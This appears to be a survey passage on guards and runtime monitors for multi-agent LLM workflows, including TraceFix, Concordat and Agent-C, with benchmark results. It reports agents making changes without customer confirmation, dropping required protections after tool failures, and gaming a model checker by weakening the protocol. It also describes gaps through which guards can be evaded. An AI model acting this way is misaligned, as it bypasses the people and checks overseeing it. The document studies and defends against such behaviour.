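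Every choice in a workflow has an owner. In `if approved @ Approver`, only the Approver decides, and ZipperGen adds a control message from the Approver to every other participant that appears in either branch. Scribble rejects a payment protocol in which the Payer never learns the decision, while ZipperGen accepts it and supplies the missing message.

If a ZipperGen workflow lists m1 from A to B and then m2 from C to D, it permits the messages in either order, because they share no participants and no path in the chart leads from one to the other. In a trace expression, the same sequence is a requirement that the monitors check. A ZipperGen developer who wants m2 to wait for m1 has to add a message from B to C.

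The projected programs are free of deadlock by construction, so any partial run can continue to a complete one. Bollig and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Users therefore don't need model checking to search the protocol's states for a deadlock. The theorem covers runs that finish and assumes that every loop ends. A model call that never returns will still stall the workflow, and handling such calls is left to future work.

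A small experiment shows that the guarantee does little to ensure that a workflow performs its task correctly. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to write workflows that spread an arithmetic calculation over three participants, with ten runs per model and up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt every time, and all ten ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid workflow. These are old models, so their success rates matter less than which errors ZipperGen could catch. It rejected the malformed workflows before they ran but had no means of detecting the wrong arithmetic.

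### Causal Past Logic: a condition on what could have mattered

A local program often has to base a decision on events elsewhere. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions for this purpose. In the main example, a TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, an Orchestrator proposes to merge it, and a Committer decides whether to do so. The TestRunner and the Security agent may revise their results at any time. The Committer may merge only if the tests and the scan have both passed, no later failure of either is visible, and both results concern the proposed patch.

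An event is visible to the Committer if a chain of messages and local steps leads from it to the Committer's present decision. Only such events could have influenced the decision. The part of the condition about tests reads:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

Here @TestRunner means "at the TestRunner's latest visible event", and S means "since". The bracketed formula is true if the status was passed at some point and has been neither failed nor pending since. The TestRunner's program can evaluate the formula by storing only its truth value at the previous event, not the whole history, because "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous event.

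| TestRunner's event | Status | Does the pass still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts on patch 7 | pending | no |
| 2. Required tests pass | passed | yes |
| 3. Sends report to Committer | passed | yes |
| 4. Starts an extra test | checking | yes |
| 5. Extra test fails | failed | no |
| 6. Sends update to Committer | failed | no |

ZipperGen attaches three things to every message: a count of the visible events from each participant (a vector clock), the truth value of each part of the condition at the latest of those events, and the variables that the condition mentions. The report sent at event 3 arrives with "TestRunner: 3 events, pass stands, patch 7". The Committer's program has no earlier TestRunner events, so it copies this entry. When the update arrives with a count of 6, it replaces the entry, and the condition becomes false. If the two messages arrive in the opposite order, the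 program keeps the entry with the higher count. Entries also travel through third parties. If the Orchestrator has received the entry recording the failure before it proposes the merge, its proposal to the Committer includes that entry.

The Committer's program evaluates the condition just before it chooses a branch, so a false result can block the merge or pass the case to a human. This makes the condition a guard, unlike the JADE monitors. Bollig proved in Lean that the value computed from these entries always equals the value the logic's definition assigns to the condition. The proof covers the algorithm but not its Python implementation.

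The guard is correct only relative to what the Committer can see. If the update from event 6 is still in transit, the guard allows the merge, although a central log ordered by sending time would already show the failure. The Committer cannot distinguish a delayed update from no update. The developer could make the Committer ask for the current status before each merge, which would shorten the period when this can happen but not eliminate it.

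A formula about a participant with no visible events counts as false, so the condition "a pass is visible" blocks the merge until news of a pass arrives. The condition "no failure is visible", however, would allow a merge before the TestRunner had sent anything. In the opening example, C could wait until A's sending of m1 is visible, but the guard will block m2 forever if no chain of messages ever leads from A to C. The merge guard also relies on the status that the TestRunner's program has stored, so if a language model sets that status to passed without running the tests, the guard will allow the merge.

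For the code-review guard, the monitor took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grows with the number of participants, from 1.1 kilobytes for two to 17 kilobytes for 32 in a synthetic test with 16 conditions. With eight participants, 128 conditions and 128 variables, it reached 58 kilobytes, and an event took about 3 milliseconds. These timings exclude network and model time. No experiment has yet measured how many bad merges such a guard stops in real use, or how many good ones it delays.

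Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write these guards, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. In the harder of two tasks, the agent had to express that a pass stands until a later failure cancels it. All three runs ended with a guard that gave the right result on all 27 possible histories of three updates. In one run, the agent first put "since" outside the @ operator, which applied it to the wrong participant's history. The agent's own tests exposed the mistake. The task involved only one item under review, so it did not test whether the agent would check that a pass belongs to the right patch.

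## TraceFix: a model-checked protocol enforced on channels and locks

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the protocol, whereas Scribble and DecAMon start from one that a person has written. The language model's draft may contain a deadlock, a state in which agents wait on each other and none can act. A program called a model checker therefore searches the draft for errors, and the language model repairs those it finds. A guard then enforces part of the checked protocol while the agents run.

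The agents in TraceFix work independently and share resources such as files, build servers and laboratory instruments. Each resource has a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. Locks stop two agents from changing the same resource at once, but they can cause deadlocks. If a developer agent holds the code repository and waits for the build server, while a testing agent holds the build server and waits for the repository, neither can continue.

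### Searching every order of events

TraceFix relies on TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport developed for describing a system as a state machine. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used it on critical services (Brooker and Desai, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*). TLA+ descriptions are mathematical formulas, which many programmers find hard to write. PlusCal, which Lamport (2009) presents in *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*, looks like a simple programming language and translates automatically into TLA+.

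A model checker called TLC then explores the states that the result can reach. In the payment protocol, a state would record how far each agent has got in its program and which messages are waiting in each channel. TLC begins at the starting state, tries every step that any agent could take next, and continues until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks a required property, it prints the list of steps that led there, called a counterexample. Ordinary testing covers only the orders of events that happen to occur, so a protocol can pass many tests and still freeze when one message arrives late.

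The number of states can grow very quickly. Lamport's check of a resource-sharing algorithm took about 15 seconds with three processes and 15 minutes with four, on a computer of the time. Users therefore limit the model, for example by capping how many messages a channel can hold, and the check is exhaustive only within those limits.

Two features of PlusCal matter for agents. The first is `either ... or`, which leaves a choice open so that TLC explores both branches. TraceFix uses it for decisions that a language model will make. For example, a reviewer may accept a draft or send it back, and the protocol has to work in both cases, even if the model almost always accepts.

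The second is the label, a name that marks where a step begins. Everything between one label and the next happens at once. A misplaced label can cause a deadlock, as in this simplified version of the Payer:

```
choose: either { wait_yes: receive(approve); send(paid) }
        or     { wait_no:  receive(reject);  send(declined) }
```

Here the Payer picks a branch in one step and waits for the message in a later one. TLC will find the case where the Payer is waiting for approve but the Approver sends reject. Deleting the labels `wait_yes` and `wait_no` makes the Payer choose a branch and receive its message in a single step, so it can enter only the branch whose message has arrived. Xia and colleagues traced seven of their 29 repairs to this mistake.

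### From a task description to a checked protocol

The starting point is a task description in ordinary language. It names the participants, the resources and who can talk to whom, but not the order of events. From this, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a topology, which is a list of agents, locks and channels with the message labels that each channel may carry. (Some tasks also have counters for supplies that run out.) The payment protocol needs no locks, and its channels would be:

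| Channel | Permitted labels |
|---|---|
| Requester to Approver | request |
| Approver to Payer | approve, reject |
| Payer to Requester | paid, declined |

An automatic check confirms that the topology is well formed, for example that every channel connects two declared agents. The model then writes a PlusCal process for each agent, and TLC checks four properties:

- No two agents ever hold the same lock.
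- The agents never reach a deadlock.
- No agent finishes while it still holds a lock.
- No messages remain in the channels once all agents have finished.

If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample, the topology and the code. It edits the code, and TLC checks the new version. This repeats until TLC finds no violations.

This kind of loop predates its use with language models. *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (Egolf, Schultz and Tripakis, 2024) presents a tool that fills the gaps in an unfinished TLA+ protocol by systematic search, using counterexamples to rule out candidates. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) presents a faster successor that is also guaranteed, under common assumptions, to stop when no correct protocol exists. TraceFix offers no such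 guarantee, since the language model could keep making bad repairs forever, but it has the advantage that it can start from a plain description.

Models seem able to use this sort of feedback. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received the exact steps that their formal descriptions of a system got wrong. The repaired descriptions also passed on cases the models had not been shown.

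TraceFix produced a protocol that passed TLC for all 48 tasks in its benchmark. Thirty passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs each. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed on the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 hard ones. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with checks that ran out of time, three with syntax errors and one with messages left in a channel. Writing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

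All nine tasks that used only locks passed immediately. The model had the agents take locks in alphabetical order, a standard way to prevent circular waits. In the difficult tasks, agents also exchanged messages and could repeat earlier steps.

### An analyst that stops too early

In one of the hard tasks, seven agents produced a long survey paper. Four researchers each wrote a section, a data analyst made their figures, a reviewer accepted sections or sent them back, and an editor assembled the paper. In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst served one request from each researcher and then stopped. This works whenever the reviewer accepts every section the first time.

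TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. Its essential part is short:

1. The analyst answers the last researcher's first request and stops.
2. The reviewer asks researcher D for a revision.
3. D sends the analyst new data and waits for figures.
4. The reviewer waits for D's revised section.
5. The editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

The analyst will never read D's second message, so three agents wait forever. In the repaired protocol, the analyst accepts requests from any researcher in any order and stops only when each has reported that it is done. The next check found the same mistake in the reviewer, which had been counting approvals. After a similar repair there, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

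Six of the 20 deadlocks happened because a central agent stopped too early. A failed tool call can cause the same problem, because an agent that retries may send one more message than the central agent expected.

### What the guard checks

TraceFix copies each agent's checked PlusCal process into that agent's prompt, but it builds the guard from the topology alone. The guard lets an agent send or receive a message only if the topology declares the channel and the message has a permitted label. It lets an agent take or release a lock only if the topology declares that lock.

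In the payment protocol, the guard would block an approve message from the Requester to the Payer, because there is no channel in that direction. It would also block approve on the channel from the Payer to the Requester, where that label is not permitted. But if the Payer sent paid before anyone had approved the request, the guard would let the message through, because paid is a permitted label on a declared channel.

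The guard checks each operation independently of earlier ones, so it accepts any sequence of declared operations. In Schneider's terms, it is a security automaton with a single state. TLC verified a particular order of steps, but the guard does not enforce that order, which appears only as an instruction in the agents' prompt.

Locks work the same way. The lock software makes a second agent wait, so two agents can't hold the same lock, but it doesn't check the order in which an agent takes several locks. If the verified protocol has every agent take lock A before lock B, the guard won't stop an agent from taking B first, which can cause the circular wait that TLC had ruled out.

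The guard also checks only coordination. It does not check agents' use of their other tools and, like NEST's switches, it ignores the values in messages.

### Four runtimes on 48 simulated tasks

To find out whether all this helps, Xia and colleagues ran every task in four ways:

- **Guard:** agents have the verified protocol in their prompts, and the guard rejects undeclared operations.
- **Prompts only:** agents have the same prompts and tools, but nothing checks operations against the topology.
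- **Mediator:** a separate component carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents and makes departures from the protocol impossible.
- **Chat only:** agents talk in a shared chat room, without the protocol, channels or locks.

The tasks come from 16 scenarios, such as software development, medical consultation and semiconductor manufacturing, each at three levels of difficulty. A simulator plays the part of the outside world and records which of a task's objectives the agents achieve. It can also make tools fail, for example by having a build crash. The team used two models, gpt-5-mini and the weaker gpt-5-nano, with zero, one or two injected faults and three repetitions, for 3,456 runs in total. These are the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row:

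| Runtime | Runs meeting all objectives | Average share of objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Prompts only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Chat only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% | 61.2% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress, such as two agents that endlessly give way to each other.

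The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the guard. The guard raised full completion by about 12 percentage points and cut deadlock and livelock by more than half, which is a large effect for a check that ignores order. A plausible reason is that a message with the wrong label would otherwise sit unread while its sender waits for an answer, whereas with a rejection the sender learns of the problem at once. The guard rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. The results do not show how many of these would have caused harm, or whether any were useful messages missing from the topology.

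With gpt-5-nano, rejections rose to 2,350. Average completion was about 15 points lower than with gpt-5-mini in the two runtimes that enforced the protocol, and 30 to 36 points lower in the other two. Enforcement therefore helped more with the weaker model. It may help less with today's best models, which are far stronger than either of these, but the experiment did not test that.

A prompt alone can greatly reduce deadlocks, as a separate study, *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), found using the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock problem. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. When the agents acted simultaneously without talking, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs when the prompt told even-numbered agents to reach for the right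 fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. TraceFix's guard could not have supplied this rule, because reaching for either fork is a declared operation.

Xia and colleagues attribute the 8.8% of runs that still got stuck under the guard to agents that departed from the verified order. This probably explains many of those runs, but it may not explain all of them, because 4.5% of runs also got stuck under the mediator, where agents could not depart from the order. The team proposes next to record each agent's position in its verified process and reject steps taken out of turn. Other guards, including *Concordat* (2026), already enforce the order of steps.

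### Why the strict mediator finished fewer tasks

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and resource conflicts. This contradicts the project's web page, where Xia and colleagues state that the guard matched or beat the alternatives on all metrics. But the mediator fully completed only 44.7% of runs, far fewer than prompts without a guard. Deadlock and livelock explain little of this shortfall, because more than half of the mediator's runs missed at least one objective, while at most 4.5% of all runs both got stuck and missed an objective.

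The main cause was tool failures. When a tool failed in a way the protocol didn't cover, the mediator had no alternative, and the remaining objectives stayed undone. These runs still met 78.4% of their objectives on average, so many of them did most of the work and stalled near the end. Under the guard, an agent could work around a broken tool by retrying, asking another agent or doing things in a different order, though the same freedom also lets agents break the verified order.

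*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in fixed workflows. In 19 scenarios with failing tools, a fixed workflow failed silently three times when several faults coincided. A router that searched for another path through the remaining tools, and called a language model only if there was none, handled all 19 scenarios with nine model calls. An agent that called the model for every decision made 123 calls.

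However, an agent that improvises after a failure may also drop a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (*The Detour Is the Danger*, 2026) gave agents tasks with a required protection, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the first three calls to the protective service fail. Without a guard, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only seven of those with the protection intact.

They then compared two versions of a guard. Both blocked any action whose protection was missing, but the second also showed the agent which conditions were unmet and how to satisfy them with the tools it already had. Neither let a violation through in 576 runs, half of them without injected failures. When the protective service failed, the extra guidance raised GPT-4o mini's completed tasks from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash's from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The gain was small for Qwen Plus, and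 DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly all its tasks even with blocking alone.

The rules in that guard describe what must be true before an action, not which steps must come first. For instance, an exact copy of a file has to exist before an agent changes it, but any tool can make the copy. An agent can therefore replace a broken backup service without violating the rule. This suggests that the mediator's strictness was less of a problem than its lack of any permitted way around a failed step. More branches for failures in the protocol might have helped, although someone would have to foresee those failures.

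### Verified and unverified protocols under the same guard

Xia and colleagues also tested whether model checking itself was useful, which the comparison of runtimes does not show. For each of 15 tasks, they ran a protocol that had failed TLC and one that had passed, with the same guard and the same injected faults. Deadlock and livelock fell from 31.1% of runs with the failed protocols to 14.1% with those that passed (about 42 and 19 of 135 runs). Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

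The difference was smallest when no tools failed and largest when the simulator injected faults. This fits the survey-paper example, where the mistake mattered only if an agent had to repeat a step. The difference was also clearest for protocols in which TLC had found a deadlock.

One software task shows that the failure in a counterexample may not be the one that occurs in practice. The unverified protocol allowed the circular wait between a developer agent and a testing agent described earlier, and had a reviewer that stopped too early. None of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock, but average completion fell from 100% without faults to 70.8% with two faults. The verified protocol stayed at 100% throughout.

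The test covers only tasks whose first draft failed the check. Checking did not change the protocol for the 30 tasks whose first draft passed, so the reduction in deadlock and livelock averaged over all 48 tasks would be closer to five percentage points than 17. That may still be worth a few dollars and ten minutes per task, particularly for a protocol that will run many times.

### What the check leaves out

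TLC's result holds only within the limits of the model, which by default let each channel hold up to three messages. The team repeated the check for five of the hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed at every limit. The fifth, a manufacturing task, ran out of time at all three, even with 300 seconds, although it is one of the 48 protocols that TLC verified in under a minute. Xia and colleagues explain that some hard tasks fit the time budget only with a lower limit or a simpler model of retries.

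Those simplifications weaken the result. When a check timed out, the language model could make it finish by removing branches or retries from the protocol's description. The simulator kept the retries, so the agents could meet situations that TLC had not checked. In the paired test, one protocol whose check had timed out did no worse than its verified replacement, and another did only moderately worse.

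*TLA-Prover* (2026) describes a related problem in which a model passes TLC by stating a property that is always true. TraceFix is less exposed to this because it always checks the same four properties. But a protocol whose agents do less has fewer ways to violate those properties, and TLC does not check whether the protocol still accomplishes the task.

Xia and colleagues also chose not to check liveness properties, because a rule that every run must end would exclude legitimate protocols, such as one that lets a reviewer reject a draft any number of times. Lamport notes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that a model without liveness properties can expose a system that does something wrong but not one that fails to do something. TLC would therefore pass a protocol in which two agents give way to each other forever.

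The evidence for the whole pipeline comes from one team, which also wrote the tasks, simulators and objectives. The 432 runs per runtime repeat 48 tasks nine times each, so they are less informative than 432 different tasks would be. The injected faults were broken tools, so the runs did not test attacks. A prompt-injected agent could send any declared message at the worst moment, and the guard would accept it.

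Some tasks may not need a team. A single gpt-5-mini agent working through a task in sequence cost about $0.10 per run and took 304 seconds, while the guarded team cost $0.19 and took 93 seconds. Xia and colleagues do not report how many tasks the single agent completed. They recommend TraceFix only where several agents must share something that they cannot copy. A laboratory's mass spectrometer is one example, whereas programmers can give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the results later.

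## Concordat and Agent-C: restricting which tool an agent may call next

A guard that records earlier steps, which TraceFix's does not, can work out which steps are legal next. *Concordat*, a Python library by the independent researcher Milad Sikaroudi, does this on every turn and gives the model only the tools that the protocol permits at that point. Agent-C instead lets the model propose any call and checks it against the rules before it runs. The experiments with both systems involve a single agent serving a customer, so the protocol mostly concerns the order of that agent's tool calls.

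### A refund agent as a state machine

In Concordat, a developer writes an agent as a Python class, whose methods are the agent's tools. A label on each method gives the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows, such as `when="verified", then="awaiting_approval"`. The library combines these labels into a finite-state machine. One example is an agent that handles refunds:

| State | Permitted step | Next state |
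|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | verified, or denied if the check fails |
| verified | propose_refund | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | approve_refund (a person decides) | refunded or denied |

The model can request approval, but only a person can give it. Like NEST's switches, the protocol does not check the values in a step, so the agent could propose a refund of 90 and then request approval for 900.

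A Concordat protocol also names its final states, and one step may lead to several possible states, depending for example on a tool's result. The library accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

- It has at least one final state.
- Final states permit no actions.
- Every permitted action has at least one possible next state.
- Every state is reachable from the start.
- Every state can reach a final state.

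The last condition rules out dead ends. If a developer added a state for missing documents but no step that leaves it, the library would report an error as soon as Python loaded the class. The condition requires only that a way out exists, so an agent that could ask for the same documents forever would pass if it could also do something else.

A program called a runner connects the class to the model. At the start, the refund agent's tool list contains only `verify_identity`. If the model calls another tool, the runner returns an error without running the tool. In the first live trial, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. So Sikaroudi added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and listed the currently permitted actions at the end of each tool result.

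### Rejecting a subclass that skips approval

A subclass inherits its parent class's methods and can add new ones. Suppose a team writes a subclass of its company's approved RefundAgent and adds a tool, `instant_refund`, that leads straight from start to refunded. Concordat rejects the subclass and reports that the parent reaches refunded only through `verify_identity`, `propose_refund` and `approve_refund`.

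To detect this, the library explores every state of the subclass while tracking the set K of states the parent could be in at the same point. Calling a tool that the parent also has moves K forward, and calling a new tool leaves K unchanged. Whenever the subclass enters a state that also exists in the parent, that state must be in K. In the example, K begins as {start}. Calling `instant_refund` leaves K unchanged but moves the subclass to refunded, which is not in K, so the check fails. A separate rule prevents a subclass from turning a human decision into an automatic one.

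The check compares the names of states and tools, not what their code does. By its definition, a subclass would pass if `instant_refund` paid the customer and then returned to start, or if it kept `verify_identity` in its place but rewrote it to accept everyone. The check is therefore useful against careless extensions but weak against deliberate ones.

### Customers who resist confirming

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another serves that customer using tools and a written policy. In its 50 airline tasks, the agent must describe any booking, change or cancellation and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A run passes if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

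The Concordat agent has two main states, chatting and confirmed. In the chatting state, it can call only lookup tools. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves it to the confirmed state, where it can also call the tools that change the database. Any other customer message moves it back to chatting.

τ-bench's customers normally confirm without fuss. With them, the standard agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 made every change directly after a yes, and both agents passed 44 of the 50 tasks. For the main experiment, Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to resist the first request to confirm each change, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

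| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but resisted confirming. The standard agent made a new booking that the customer had not requested, also changed the original reservation, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, received one, and made the single correct change.

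Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both agents were equally likely to break the rule. That probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Haiku and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for gpt-4.1. The test assumes independent runs, but the Haiku runs repeat the same 50 tasks up to three times, so the Haiku figure overstates the evidence.

The effect on task success is less clear. With Haiku, 13 runs passed only with the standard agent and six only with Concordat. McNemar's test, which compares such pairs, gives p = 0.17. With gpt-4.1, seven runs passed only with the standard agent and nine only with Concordat (p = 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the experiment is too small to rule out a modest reduction in task success with Concordat.

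Sikaroudi read the 13 Haiku runs in which the standard agent succeeded and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after several refusals, whereas the standard agent went ahead without permission. Before the gpt-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added instructions to keep asking and not to treat resistance as a reason for a transfer. The Concordat agent then transferred seven customers, and the standard agent transferred 11. Because the model changed at the same time, the experiment can't show how much the new instructions helped.

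### What counted as a yes

The zeros in the table follow partly from the design of the experiment. The guard lets the agent call the writing tools only if the customer's latest message contains a yes, and the metric counts a violation only if a change follows a message without one. Both use the same test, so a correctly working guard must score zero. The main finding is how often the standard agent made unconfirmed changes. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of those changes. In 47 cases the customer had clearly not confirmed anything, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

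The shared test also hides mistakes that the guard could make. The guard would accept "yes, but not that one". After any yes, the agent can use every writing tool with any arguments until the customer's next message, so it could make a different change from the one it described.

A customer's yes may also answer a question other than whether to make the change. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline run in which the agent asked whether a passenger's date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes and asked the agent to just update the name, and the agent changed the reservation. The paper counts this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date but not the change. Concordat's keyword test would have let the agent call the writing tools. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real systems. Such a button would solve most of these problems if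 it showed the exact change and authorised nothing else.

### Passing runs that broke the rules

In the first Haiku round under pressure, 13 tasks contained an unconfirmed change, and 8 of them still received τ-bench's full reward. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one. If the customer wanted the change, the final database is the same whether or not the agent waited for confirmation.

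Researchers have found the same gap in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect reward and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed 32 GPT-5 airline runs that had received full reward but that a language-model judge had flagged, and upheld 30 of the flags. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail runs. In 17, the agent accessed product data before identifying the customer, and 13 of these received full reward.

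Such figures depend heavily on which rules count. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 broke one rule in 97% to 99% of its passing runs by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. This violates the benchmark's policy but is far less serious than an unauthorised booking. Violations are also less common in some settings. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports them in only 10 of 189 successful airline runs without a guard, and explains that a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails anyway. It also cites Yu and colleagues, who found violations in 17 of 98 passing runs by another model, gemma-4-26B.

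### Agent-C: a solver query for each proposed call

Concordat's airline protocol can require confirmation before a change, but it can't require that an order belong to the customer asking about it, which would require a guard to compare values from different steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, in which developers write rules that make such comparisons, using words like Before and After.

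One rule for τ-bench's retail tasks requires the agent to identify a customer before it retrieves an order. Agent-C translates the rule into logic roughly as follows, where t and t′ are positions in the trace:

Whenever the agent calls `get_order_details(o)`, one of its earlier calls to `find_user_id_by_email` has returned the ID of the customer who owns order `o`.

The full rule also requires that the order exists and that the lookup succeeded. Agent-C finds out who owns the order by reading the shop's database through a function that the tool's developer supplies.

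When the model proposes a call, Agent-C gives three things to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together:

(the trace so far) ∧ (the proposed call as the next step) ∧ (the rules)

If the solver finds a solution, at least one way of continuing the run satisfies the rules, and the call may go ahead. If no solution exists, the call would break a rule whatever happened afterwards.

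In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The model proposes get_order_details as its first call. The rule requires an earlier lookup and the trace contains none, so the conditions have no solution. After a lookup that returns Sofia's ID, the same call passes if the order is hers. DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as its judge, allowed the agent to retrieve and disclose the order without any lookup.

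Agent-C runs this query as soon as the model has written the call's last argument. If the call fails the check and the developer controls the model's text generation, Agent-C backtracks by erasing the call and having the model generate another from the same point. Commercial providers usually don't give developers that control, so with their models Agent-C discards the answer and sends the whole prompt again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but backtracking generates fewer tokens. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, it cut output from 600 to 359 tokens per call to the agent and raised successful runs from 36.5% to 42.1%.

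Kamath and colleagues report two main measures. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that both follow it and complete the task.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
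| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The Agent-C paper also introduces 17 retail scenarios in which a customer tries to obtain something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful action in 29% of these without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The utility gains may come from removing violations rather than from completing more tasks, because a run that completes its task but breaks a rule counts as a failure here. Agent-C's correctness proof predicts the 100% conformance, but only to the rules its developers encoded, which may be looser than the written policy. The retail policy, for example, allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The encoded version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it relies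 on the refund tool to check that the card belongs to the customer.

Confirmation is also a weak point. Kamath and colleagues added an action_confirmed tool, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval. The solver can check that this call came before the change, but not that the customer agreed. A model that mistakes "just do it" for consent could record a confirmation and proceed. Concordat's keyword test is crude, but it is applied to the customer's own message.

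### Withholding a tool or rejecting a call

If the guard withholds an illegal tool, the agent doesn't waste turns on it. In the first Haiku round under pressure, the Concordat agent attempted only one change before getting a yes. However, withholding works only when the tool's name is enough to decide whether a call is legal. If a refund of 90 is legal and one of 900 is not, the guard has to offer the tool and check the amount when the agent calls it.

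The developers of Manus, a commercial agent, advise against adding or removing tools during a run. Tool descriptions usually sit near the start of the prompt, so changing them makes the provider discard the saved computation for everything after them. The model may also become confused when earlier steps mention tools that no longer exist, as happened in Concordat's first trial. Manus keeps every description in the prompt and uses masking, which blocks the tokens that would begin the name of an unavailable tool. The saved computation may matter less when conversations are short. Concordat cost slightly less than the standard agent in the two Haiku rounds with published costs, probably because it sent fewer tool descriptions. It cost more than the standard agent with gpt-4.1, whose conversations were longer.

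If a guard rejects calls instead, telling the agent what to do next helps, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often repeat a forbidden call when the guard only blocks it. Their guard can respond in two ways. The first returns the broken rule and a suggested next call as text, for example telling a travel-booking agent to check the distance before it books a train. The second also masks the names of forbidden tools and makes useful ones more likely while the model writes.

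Each score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. On one set of office tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a guard, 72% with text advice and 57% with masking. Llama 3.1, an older and weaker model, sometimes failed to act on the advice, and masking raised its scores on the same benchmark from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. But on a second benchmark's banking tasks, Llama's score rose from 0% to 76% with advice and only 43% with masking. A model's strength alone therefore does not predict which method will help it more.

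### Duties to act later

A rule such as "after each refund, send a confirmation" is a liveness property, which no guard can enforce by blocking a call. Agent-C's solver accepts the refund because the confirmation could still come later. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and queries the solver again. If the confirmation is missing, Agent-C records that the run ended in error, but the refund has already gone through.

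ContrAgent, the guard that Xiao and colleagues developed, reminds the agent while it can still act. It compiles each rule into a state machine whose verdict can be that the rule has permanently failed or that a duty is still open. It handles two kinds of duty differently:

- **On the next action:** if a refund requires a confirmation as the agent's very next action, ContrAgent tells the agent so and rejects any other call.
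- **At some point:** if the confirmation may come at any time, ContrAgent leaves the duty open and lets the agent continue. At the end of the session it lists the open duties and asks the agent to perform them. A duty that remains undone counts as a violation.

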